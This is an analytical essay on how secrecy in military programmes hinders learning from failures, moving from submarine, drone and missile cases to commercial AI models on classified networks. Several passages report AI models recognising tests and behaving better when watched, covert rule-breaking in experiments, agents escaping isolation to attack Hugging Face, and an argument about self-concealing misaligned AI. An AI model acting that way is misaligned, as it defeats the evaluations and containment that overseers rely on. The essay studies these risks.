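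SUBSAFE concentrates on the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. A shipyard must provide written proof that each part meets the requirements, such as test results for a particular piece of steel. The engineers who set those requirements do not answer to the manager responsible for the budget and schedule, and separate auditors check the work. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes how the programme also retrains people every year and uses the loss of *Thresher* to remind them why the rules exist.

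Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, that the Navy had lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years between 1915 and 1963. Since then it had lost only one, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. If the old rate had continued to the present, about 20 more submarines would have sunk.

That comparison probably overstates the programme's success, because submarines of the 1920s were primitive, and crews, rescue equipment and basic designs have since improved. SUBSAFE also failed for decades to catch an employee at a Washington State foundry who falsified strength tests on steel castings for the Navy's submarines. The fraud was discovered only in 2017, though nobody has linked a lost submarine to these castings. Still, the Navy has not lost a certified submarine in more than 60 years,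 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that secret organisations cannot learn.

This may be because the Navy kept its secrets from outsiders without dividing its own safety engineers into separate groups. In the model's terms, k for submarine safety was close to one. The Navy also had advantages that an AI programme would lack. It operates few vessels, each very expensive, and software updates do not change the properties of a steel pipe. A drone programme inside a special access compartment, with different contractors and a few cleared testers, could be as secret as a submarine programme but learn much less from other programmes.

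### Watchkeeper's published crashes

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry reports on Watchkeeper, an Army surveillance drone that can land automatically. The ministry ordered 54, and five crashed between 2014 and 2018.

In both of the first two crashes, in October 2014 and November 2015, the crew had selected an override that disabled some of the drone's protections during landing, and the software wrongly registered that the aircraft was on the ground. The ministry did not publish its reports on them until August 2016, too late to help the second crew. But one army and one manufacturer were responsible for the whole fleet, and they could have used the early findings without publishing anything.

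Two more Watchkeepers crashed into the sea off Wales within two months of each other in early 2017, apparently after false airspeed readings. In June 2018 another did not detect that it had landed and began to climb away. Its crew saw it leaving the runway and cut the engine, and the aircraft hit a tree.

Publication therefore did not stop Watchkeepers from crashing, but this is weaker evidence against openness than it appears. The model counts repetitions of one fault, and the later crashes had different immediate causes from the first two. Even a good report on a landing override would not have fixed an airspeed sensor. It is also impossible to know how many crashes there would have been if the reports had stayed secret. The case does show that openness cannot compensate for a design with many weaknesses, especially when the same organisation keeps flying the aircraft before its investigators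 have finished.

### Ding's rival explanation

Ding traces accidents involving military software mainly to how armed forces buy it. Under the traditional waterfall model, a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Users try the system near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. As a result, confusing displays remain, developers fail to anticipate how crews will use the equipment, and some faults that testers find go unrepaired.

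This explanation fits Dhahran well. The developers expected crews to move and restart their Patriots frequently, but the crews left them running for days. It also fits the 2003 shootdowns, since the Army had put software into service with known weaknesses and left soldiers to deal with them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades studying Patriot crews, told Ding that developers considered a system finished once the buying process was over.

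Two of Ding's other cases centre on the design of a display. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its radar system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued for a display that showed whether an aircraft was going up or down. His company rejected the idea, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times.

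In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Crews disliked its touch-screen steering so much that they regularly switched the screens off. The Navy asked for their views only after the collision, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls. It could have learned that the screens were confusing by asking sailors before it bought them, and the sailors would not have needed a security clearance from another programme to answer.

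The fourth case, from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, went better. An Air Force planning program had trouble handling the number of flights, and its developers, who were used to working closely with users, made several fixes within 12 hours. At Dhahran, finished software had taken ten days to arrive. The comparison is not entirely fair, because sending an update to a planning office is easier than installing one on missile batteries across a war zone. Ding also acknowledges that Kabul was a single mission lasting a few weeks.

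Ding compares his explanation with two established theories of accidents, but not with one based on secrecy. Secrecy and poor software development could work together, because classification might stop a developer from watching real crews at work, or stop a crew from seeing what earlier tests had found. From outside, either problem would look like poor software development. To separate the effects of secrecy from those of software development, a researcher could compare secret and open programmes that develop software in the same way. Ding's four cases are too few for this comparison, and all are American, partly because he could get the records and interviews.

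His work also suggests why an organisation might not recognise a design fault even when it has all the evidence. Military officers usually run accident inquiries, and he argues that they tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. The Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never the company that developed the radar system. Blaming the crew lowers q in the model. If the inquiry has not identified the design fault, other crews will not learn about it from the report, however widely it is shared.

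### Sagan's near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War, the Stanford University political scientist Scott Sagan found a mixture of secrecy and ordinary organisational failure. He wanted to know whether careful management explained the military's record of no accidental nuclear explosion or war. Using declassified documents and interviews, he found many more close calls than the public had known about.

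Two false warnings of missile attack on the United States had similar causes. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators became confused. On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data again got into a live warning system, at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado. Screens showed a large Soviet attack, and crews prepared to respond before officers checked other sensors and established that there was none.

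Sagan argues that such organisations fail to learn because the causes of a near miss are often unclear, people who fear blame leave things out of their reports, and units interpret what happened in ways that protect their own interests. Secrecy makes all of this worse because it keeps outsiders and other parts of the organisation from checking the official explanation. He does not claim that secrecy alone produced the repetition. Seventeen years separated the two false alarms, so the people who remembered the first may have retired.

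The near misses could also reasonably be taken as evidence that the military's safeguards worked, because in both cases someone checked other information and realised in time that there was no attack. Sagan answers that luck contributed too, and that an organisation which counts every lucky escape as a success will see little reason to change. After the 1979 alarm, the military did build a separate site for testing, to keep simulated attacks off the live system. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced two more false warnings.

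## What changes when the system is a general-purpose AI model or an autonomous cyber agent?

Faults in general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are rarely as definite as the Osprey's broken gear, which an investigator can hold, or the Patriot's clock error, which any programmer with the right numbers can reproduce. These models, and the cyber agents that run on them, differ from older military equipment in three ways that make their failures harder to learn from.

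### Faults that come and go

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. No component breaks when this happens, so an investigator has little to examine unless someone saved the question, the answer and the documents the model was using.

Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at random once in every 10,000 uses. The chance that a team sees no dangerous answer in 1,000 tests is:

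0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The same model would give about 2,000 dangerous answers in 20 million uses. That much use is realistic for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Users of its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, sent tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Users could therefore find far more of the rare faults than any test team, but only if someone collects what they see.

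Other faults appear only under certain conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", a rapid loss of accuracy when a model's input is unlike its training data. A targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even a change that a person would consider irrelevant can cause this loss. The paper argues from known properties of machine learning and does not measure how often brittleness occurs in weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, adds that a model can sound just as confident when it is wrong, so its operator gets no warning.

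### One model, many users

A common-cause failure occurs when a fault in a shared component makes multiple systems fail. Suppose two independent programs each misidentify one vehicle in 100. They will both be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 10,000. If both run the same AI model and the mistake comes from it, they could both be wrong about one vehicle in 100, in which case the second program adds almost no protection. An officer who checks a targeting aid against an intelligence summary may not know that the same model produced both.

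It can be hard to find out where a model is in use. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products, including Claude, within 180 days. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on military use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and it sued over the order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that defence contractors had built Claude into their own products or used it to make them. Their trade associations told the court that they had no clear guidance about such products. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) reports that in July a government lawyer said the Pentagon expected to finish removing Claude by 30 September, almost seven months after the order.

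The Pentagon was removing Claude because of a contract dispute, not a fault, and a court had suspended the removal order in late March. The Pentagon might act faster in an emergency, but officials withdrawing a dangerous model would have to do the same search through contractors' products.

Sharing a model also means that discovering a fault once can help every user, but only if the warning reaches them, as in the earlier model of recurring faults. Using several suppliers reduces the risk of a common failure, although models trained on much of the same internet text may still make some of the same mistakes.

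### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an Osprey's gearbox, some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people.

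Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, published an experiment in training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold in tests. But the models also became more likely to reason that they were being tested, and that reasoning made them behave better, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

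Most of these experiments used artificial situations, and none involved a classified system. They still give an armed force less reason to rely on tests done before a model is deployed, and make records of its behaviour in use more valuable. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as when Anthropic's models attacked real organisations' systems while writing that they were in a simulation. A model on a military network could mistake a real operation for an exercise.

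### Commercial models on classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the software company Palantir, at classification levels up to Secret. According to Scientific American, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model inside classified systems. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025.

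On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It plans to use their AI on "Impact Level 6" networks, which handle secret data, and on "Impact Level 7" networks, a semi-official label for more sensitive ones. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not yet released any model to the public. The announcement therefore does not show that all eight companies' models were already in use on these networks.

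Evidence about particular operations is much thinner. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Washington Post reported that the military used Claude within the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

Official documents support part of this. In a March memorandum, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations, which implies that Claude was in such systems. The memorandum does not identify the operation or describe what Claude did. Americans for Responsible Innovation refers to targeting errors in the Iran war, but no public evidence links any of them to Claude.

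### What the developers can see

A company that runs a public chatbot can often study the conversations in which the chatbot failed, but Anthropic has no such access on the Pentagon's networks. The dispute over Claude made an unusual amount of detail public because the Pentagon's original case relied on the idea that Anthropic might have a secret way to control its models during a war.

That claim weakened as the case went on. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March the government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told an appeals court it could not see its deployed models and had no "kill switch" for them. By August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District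 of California was treating Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

OpenAI has described a very different arrangement in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published in February:

| What a developer needs | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | Anthropic cannot see them | OpenAI does not specify whether its staff can read them |
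| Warnings of risky use | Software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden uses |
| People inside | Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down | OpenAI runs the safety software from the cloud |

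Anthropic was defending itself against a claim that it could sabotage the military, so it benefited from showing that it had no access. OpenAI benefited from showing that it kept control, because it was defending a controversial agreement. The Pentagon had good reason to challenge Anthropic's evidence and did not, which makes that evidence stronger. OpenAI's description has had no comparable test.

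OpenAI has published some clauses of its agreement with the Pentagon, mainly on how the Pentagon may use the company's models. The published clauses do not require anyone to tell OpenAI about errors. OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon would set up a working group of AI laboratories, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. The group could discuss failures, though OpenAI describes its subjects only as new capabilities, privacy and national security challenges.

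Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the eight agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms, and asked whether OpenAI's had changed since February and how the Pentagon checks targeting information that AI produces. Until officials publish more, outsiders can compare only two of the companies that have supplied AI for classified work.

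Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Claude may have worked well, or analysts may have found serious errors that they were not free to describe. A company that cannot see its users' prompts has no way to tell which.

### How a correction travels

The best-documented fault in the dispute happened at a civilian public health agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency do its work. The fault was relatively easy to correct because a refusal is obvious to the user, and CDC staff could discuss what they had asked.

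A classified copy would take longer to correct. Claude cannot receive a small update as ordinary software can, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it separately before officials approve it for use. Outsiders cannot tell how long this takes, and every existing copy keeps the fault in the meantime. OpenAI's arrangement might allow faster repairs, since changing its classifiers could block a dangerous answer without replacing the model.

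The Pentagon may also distrust the correction. At the July hearing, its lawyer said officials had to ask whether someone had slipped a new guardrail, a built-in limit on what the model will do, into each new model. He cited the CDC's refusals as an example of what the military feared. Yet companies often fix dangerous behaviour by training the model to refuse certain tasks. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, a developer might train its models not to break into other people's computers. That would protect most customers, but it could hinder a military unit ordered to carry out such a break-in.

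On 25 September a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the Pentagon's suspicion some legal support by ruling two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training a model not to perform certain tasks as a way to "manipulate" it, even without bad intentions. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling concerned limits on use, not safety repairs, but a cautious developer might now hesitate to add a refusal that the Pentagon has not requested.

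Getting information about a fault from the Pentagon to the developer is even harder. Suppose an analyst notices that a model confuses two kinds of vehicle when a report contains a particular mixture of languages. The prompt includes classified intelligence, so she can't send it to the company. She could write an unclassified description, but it might leave out the detail that triggers the error. A company employee with a clearance could read the original prompt, but couldn't share it with the colleagues who train the model unless they had clearances too. Without the prompt, those colleagues might fail to reproduce the error and conclude that it was a one-off.

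The dispute has probably made developers more careful about asking how their models are used in operations. Michael complained about a remark that an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. At the hearing, the judge asked whether the executive might only have been asking if using Claude there was a good idea. The government's lawyer said no, but would not repeat the question in public. He said the supplier had become concerned "by the mere asking". Anthropic's chief executive had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

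The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in stopping suppliers from interfering with its operations. But a safety engineer needs to ask how customers are using a product and whether it suits the task. If the Pentagon can treat these questions as a sign of hostility, its suppliers have a reason not to ask them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Before that ruling, 38 employees of major AI companies warned the court that the punishment would discourage the people who best understand AI from discussing its dangers.

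### Stuxnet and the outside security firm

Secret software sometimes reaches people who are free to talk about it. Stuxnet was a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers could not count on controlling it once it was inside, so they built it to find its target and act without further instructions, although it was not AI.

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting, and it warned others. By the end of September the American security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. Most were unharmed because the code began its sabotage only when it found particular industrial equipment. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws that had helped Stuxnet spread.

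Researchers could establish what Stuxnet did because they had copies of its code. Who made it is less certain. In 2012 David Sanger reported in the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had created it, and that an error in a new version had let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. Neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

The account that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz may be incomplete. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, and the code had several built-in ways of spreading. Its makers may have accepted some spread in order to reach a plant with no internet connection. If so, the infections outside Natanz were a foreseeable side effect rather than a malfunction.

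If Stuxnet's makers knew it had spread too far, they could have protected other people's computers by warning Microsoft, but doing so might have exposed their secret operation. VirusBlokAda did not face this conflict because it had no operation to protect.

An outside company might detect a military AI agent in the same way, by finding traces on its own or a customer's computers, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Stuxnet left a complete copy of itself on each machine, but an agent that runs on its owner's servers may leave only commands and altered files, which show what it did but not why. If the agent misbehaves inside its own military's classified network, an outside company probably won't see even those traces.

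### An argument about catastrophe

Some people worry that secrecy could turn small AI failures into a very large one. A misaligned model is one that pursues something other than what its developers intended. The argument has four premises:

1. A misaligned model misbehaves in small ways before it does great harm.
2. Secrecy hides these early warnings from people who would understand them.
3. Armed forces therefore give the model more users and more authority.
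4. When the model fails again, it does much more damage.

OpenAI's agents showed signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face, which is some evidence that early warnings occur. The company's response was inadequate, so seeing a warning is not enough. But a model that can recognise a test might behave well until people trust it. There would then be few early incidents for secrecy to hide, and the danger would come from too few people examining the model in other ways.

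The claim that secrecy hides warnings is stronger for the classified copy of a model than for the model as a whole. When a military and the public use similar models, researchers can find many of the same faults in the public version. Public testing reveals less if the military has special versions, such as Claude Gov, or early access to models with few civilian users. Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun to use it.

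A defender of the military can reply that its users watch AI more closely and restrict access more tightly. This argument has some merit. The users have clearances, the networks are separate from the internet, and software scores the prompts sent to Claude Gov for risk. An agent confined to an isolated network can do less harm than one on the open internet. Soldiers also have a strong reason to notice when a tool could get them killed.

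But restricting access doesn't ensure that anyone who has it is looking for problems. The public record does not show who reads Claude's risk scores or what they do about a high one. GAO's survey found similar uncertainty about monitoring on some Pentagon AI projects. Staff also created hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months, far too many for people to watch individually. Separation can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked Hugging Face.

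Wider deployment is the easiest premise to document. In about a year and a half, the Pentagon went from having one company's model on classified systems to having agreements with eight more companies. It is much less clear that hiding warnings caused this expansion. Hegseth has openly accepted the risk of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, so he might have expanded the use of AI even after hearing about more failures. The Pentagon also removed Claude because of a disagreement over terms, even though Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities", so reliability does not seem to have decided either the expansion or the removal.

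A later failure could be larger, depending on what people let the models do. A shared fault could affect many commands on the same day, while a worn gear is unlikely to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack during a border dispute and returns fire, which could start a war. A mistake by a model that only summarises documents would do harm only if a person acted on it, and several people might notice the problem first.

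OpenAI's agreement partly limits this authority. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, not on weapons themselves. The contract also forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Warren notes that no American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the main Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI says its contract would keep today's standards even if the government later relaxed them. Other companies' models may have weaker limits or none.

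The four premises all have to hold for the argument to work. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument 24 per cent:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has the data to replace them with measurements. Even a much lower probability could justify precautions if the result might be a war. But the evidence so far better supports the narrower conclusion that secrecy can let a shared fault persist and affect more people than it otherwise would.

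### Developing advanced AI in secret

The argument is stronger when a model is developed in secret, not just used in secret, because outsiders have no public version to study. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will build one before 2030.

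Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard about it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer, and to use it in the meantime to build more powerful systems. Perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the AGI was safe. Company leaders and a few officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously, and would avoid consulting outside experts for fear of leaks.

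He distinguishes ordinary failures from those that lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. A small team can survive many failures that stay visible, but he argues that a single self-concealing failure could be catastrophic once a system is more capable than the people checking it. Secrecy would then exclude most of the people who might have caught it. He also fears that whoever controlled the system could use it to take power.

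Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard anyway, and that China will learn of an American project through spying. The Manhattan Project hid its work from most of Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

He proposes that companies report their best internal results, publish their case for believing that a system is safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He does not want companies to publish the models themselves, because terrorists could then use them. He says he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in any particular policy.

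One commenter on his post accepts that a small group would hold enormous power but doubts that openness would change that, because whoever chose the system's goals would still be in charge and a government that learned of the project might seize it. This is a serious objection to his hopes for democracy. It is a weaker objection to his point about safety, because outside researchers could find a fault even if they had no say over who controlled the system.

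Others doubt that a secret leap in AI capability is likely. A reply to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that progress will speed up gradually, with many competitors chasing the same profits, so a company would struggle to get far ahead unnoticed. This argument is weaker if a government funds the work and does not need to sell the result.

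The comparison with the atomic bomb also doesn't fully support Kokotajlo's argument. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but smaller states and rival companies may not have such good sources. Publishing results could help them even if it told China nothing new. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thinks officials and companies exaggerate the harm.

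Even under his proposals, outsiders could examine only part of the problem for armed forces. Ten thousand outside researchers could search a model for hidden goals and general weaknesses, but they would not see the prompts, intelligence and sensor data that a military gives it. People inside the military would still have to find any fault that appears only with that material.

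## What does secrecy protect, and can lessons travel without giving it away?

Kokotajlo wants ten thousand outsiders to study advanced AI models, but he does not want companies to publish the models. Armed forces have more to lose from disclosure than most companies, because adversaries are trying to defeat their equipment and kill the soldiers who use it.

### The case for keeping failures secret

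An enemy who reads about a weakness can attack before anyone repairs it. Civilian software gives a rough idea of how quickly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers exploited one flaw in remote-access software within four days of its publication. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, used a language model to work out an attack from published repairs for React, a widely used web framework, in half an hour. Experienced people used to need days. Weapons take much longer to repair than websites. The Army needed ten days to get new software to Dhahran, and some Ospreys will fly with their old gears for years.

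Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the software flaws disclosed in 2026. But that figure covers all kinds of software, much of it of little interest to attackers, and a foreign intelligence service would examine a flaw in an American targeting system much more closely.

Failure reports can also reveal tactics and the limits of sensors. If investigators write that a drone lost sight of a truck under trees at a certain distance, the enemy learns where to drive its trucks. Reports can also show the enemy which of its own methods work. In 1944 British censors kept newspapers from printing exactly where German flying bombs had landed, and double agents sent the Germans false locations, which made it harder for the launch crews to correct their aim.

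In 1943 an American congressman, Andrew May, told reporters that US submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too shallow. Any Japanese officer who read this would have known to set the charges deeper. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, later blamed the remark for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. It is uncertain whether Japan learned anything from it, so his figure may be far too high.

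The last argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour, which is also the reason for the safety privilege. This applies to allies and companies as well as to witnesses. An air force might share a report on its own crash with another air force only on condition that the report is not passed on.

These reasons justify different restrictions. To protect a witness, investigators have to hide who said something, but not what broke. Tactics and sensor limits usually appear in particular passages, which an editor can remove. The danger that an enemy will exploit a fault mostly ends once everyone has repaired it.

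Secrecy also protects less when an enemy can find the fault without help. In the spring of 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared repairs. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw, and they published it within hours. An enemy can't easily test a targeting aid that exists only on a classified network, but it can test a captured drone or a commercial AI model. Keeping a fault in that drone or model secret may hide it from other users for longer than from the enemy.

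### Does the assembly argument justify closing old reports?

In July, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of weapons-test reports, arguing that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly warned that an adversary could work out something sensitive from fragments that officials had declassified separately (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

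The argument is sound in principle. Suppose one report names the radio in a drone, another mentions that the drone turns for home when it loses contact, and a budget document shows that a better radio is two years late. An enemy who reads all three can work out that jamming the radio would send the drone home, and that the time to do it is before the new radio arrives. A patient analyst could always have put this together by hand, but a language model can read thousands of pages overnight, so more adversaries are able to try.

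But the argument does little to justify closing old reports. Adversaries have had years to save copies, and they can run any AI they like on them. During the removal after the September 2001 attacks, officials still gave printed copies to news organisations, according to The Straits Times. The present restriction might slow a small armed group that has only recently become interested.

The argument is stronger for future reports, though it usually supports removing details or delaying publication rather than withholding the whole report. In the drone example, officials could remove the new radio's delivery date or wait until the radio arrives. An official who wants to withhold a whole report should be able to say what profile an enemy could build, which missing piece the report would supply, and why removing that piece would not be enough. Without such a test, officials could justify withholding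 almost any report, because almost any fact might complete an enemy's profile.

The Pentagon could also run the experiment itself by giving a cleared team an AI model and everything already public about a weapon, asking for a list of weaknesses, and then adding the new test report to see how the list changes. It has not published the results of any such trial.

Redaction also has drawbacks. Senator Warren objected that the less detailed public edition of the test office's report could hinder efforts to fix weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. But outside engineers could at least learn from that edition that there was something to ask about.

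### A ladder of audiences

Between hiding a lesson and publishing it there are several groups of people who could use it: the unit, the rest of the force, the developer, allies, outside experts with clearances and, finally, the public. Some are much more likely to leak than others. A reasonable rule is to tell a group when the harm it could avoid is greater than the expected harm from a leak:

B > p × H

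Here B is the harm that telling the group would prevent, p is the added chance that the enemy finds out because this group knows, and H is the harm the enemy could do with the knowledge.

Suppose an army has 400 drones that fly off course if their satellite signal drops out twice within a minute. An enemy who knew this could bring down 60 more of them before the army finished repairing them. The table uses made-up numbers and counts all harm in lost drones, including other people's drones with the same fault.

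| Audience | Losses avoided (B) | Added chance that the enemy learns (p) | Expected losses from a leak (p × 60) | Reveal the trigger now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit that saw the failure | 5 | 0.1% | 0.06 | Yes |
| Other units with the drone | 20 | 2% | 1.2 | Yes |
| The developer | 15 | 2% | 1.2 | Yes |
| An ally with a few of the drones | 2 | 5% | 3 | No |
| Outside experts with clearances | 3 | 1% | 0.6 | Yes |
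| The public | 2 | 90% | 54 | No |

On these numbers the army should tell the outside experts but not the ally, so it doesn't have to follow the ladder in order. It could still advise the ally not to fly the drones near jammers. It could also publish a general notice to ask all drone makers to test how their products cope with poor satellite reception. If the notice prevented one loss and gave the enemy a 1 per cent chance of guessing the trigger, it would be worth publishing, because that chance would add only 0.6 expected losses.

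The answer for the public changes as repairs continue. If H falls in proportion to u, the share of drones that still have the fault, the army should publish the trigger when:

2 > 0.9 × 60 × u

This is true when u is below about 3.7 per cent, which means fewer than 15 of the 400 drones still need the repair. The same calculation therefore supports secrecy at first and publication later.

In practice nobody would know these numbers, and estimates of B would probably be too low. An official can easily imagine an enemy reading the report, but may never have heard of another drone programme that uses the same navigation software. Even a software vendor can't easily tell how many other products contain its code, as Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, explains in Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Since the official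 may also have a reputation to protect, it would be better if people from outside the programme had a say.

### How the United States decides which software flaws to keep

The American government already makes decisions like this about software. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The government is supposed to choose between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

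*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how the U.S. government decides whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret for its own use. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency that finds a flaw sends its recommendation to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies votes, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

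The board includes the Treasury and the Department of Commerce as well as the CIA and the Pentagon, so agencies that want to use a flaw don't decide alone. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the maker should be told within seven business days where possible. The board must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret every year. If an agency reports that someone else is exploiting a flaw the board has kept secret, discussion must resume by the next business day.

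The rules also allow several options short of full disclosure. Officials can use a classified message to tell allied governments about a flaw, advise people on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or limit how American agencies use it. The White House said it was publishing the rules to build public confidence in the process.

It is hard to judge whether the process works well. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reports 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these came from reconsidering decisions made in earlier years, which suggests that the yearly review sometimes leads the government to disclose a flaw it had kept secret. But the document does not give the number of flaws the government kept, and the intelligence agencies do not collect figures on how many of the 39 have been fixed.

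Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed, but they did not give the totals. Zetter explains that some flaws never reach the board, because agencies can skip the review for any they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told her that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and not in the way the rules required.

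The best-known flaw that the government kept secret was in Microsoft Windows. The NSA exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue, which it used for more than five years, according to Washington Post reporting discussed in Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reports that the tool was so powerful that some NSA staff wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw.

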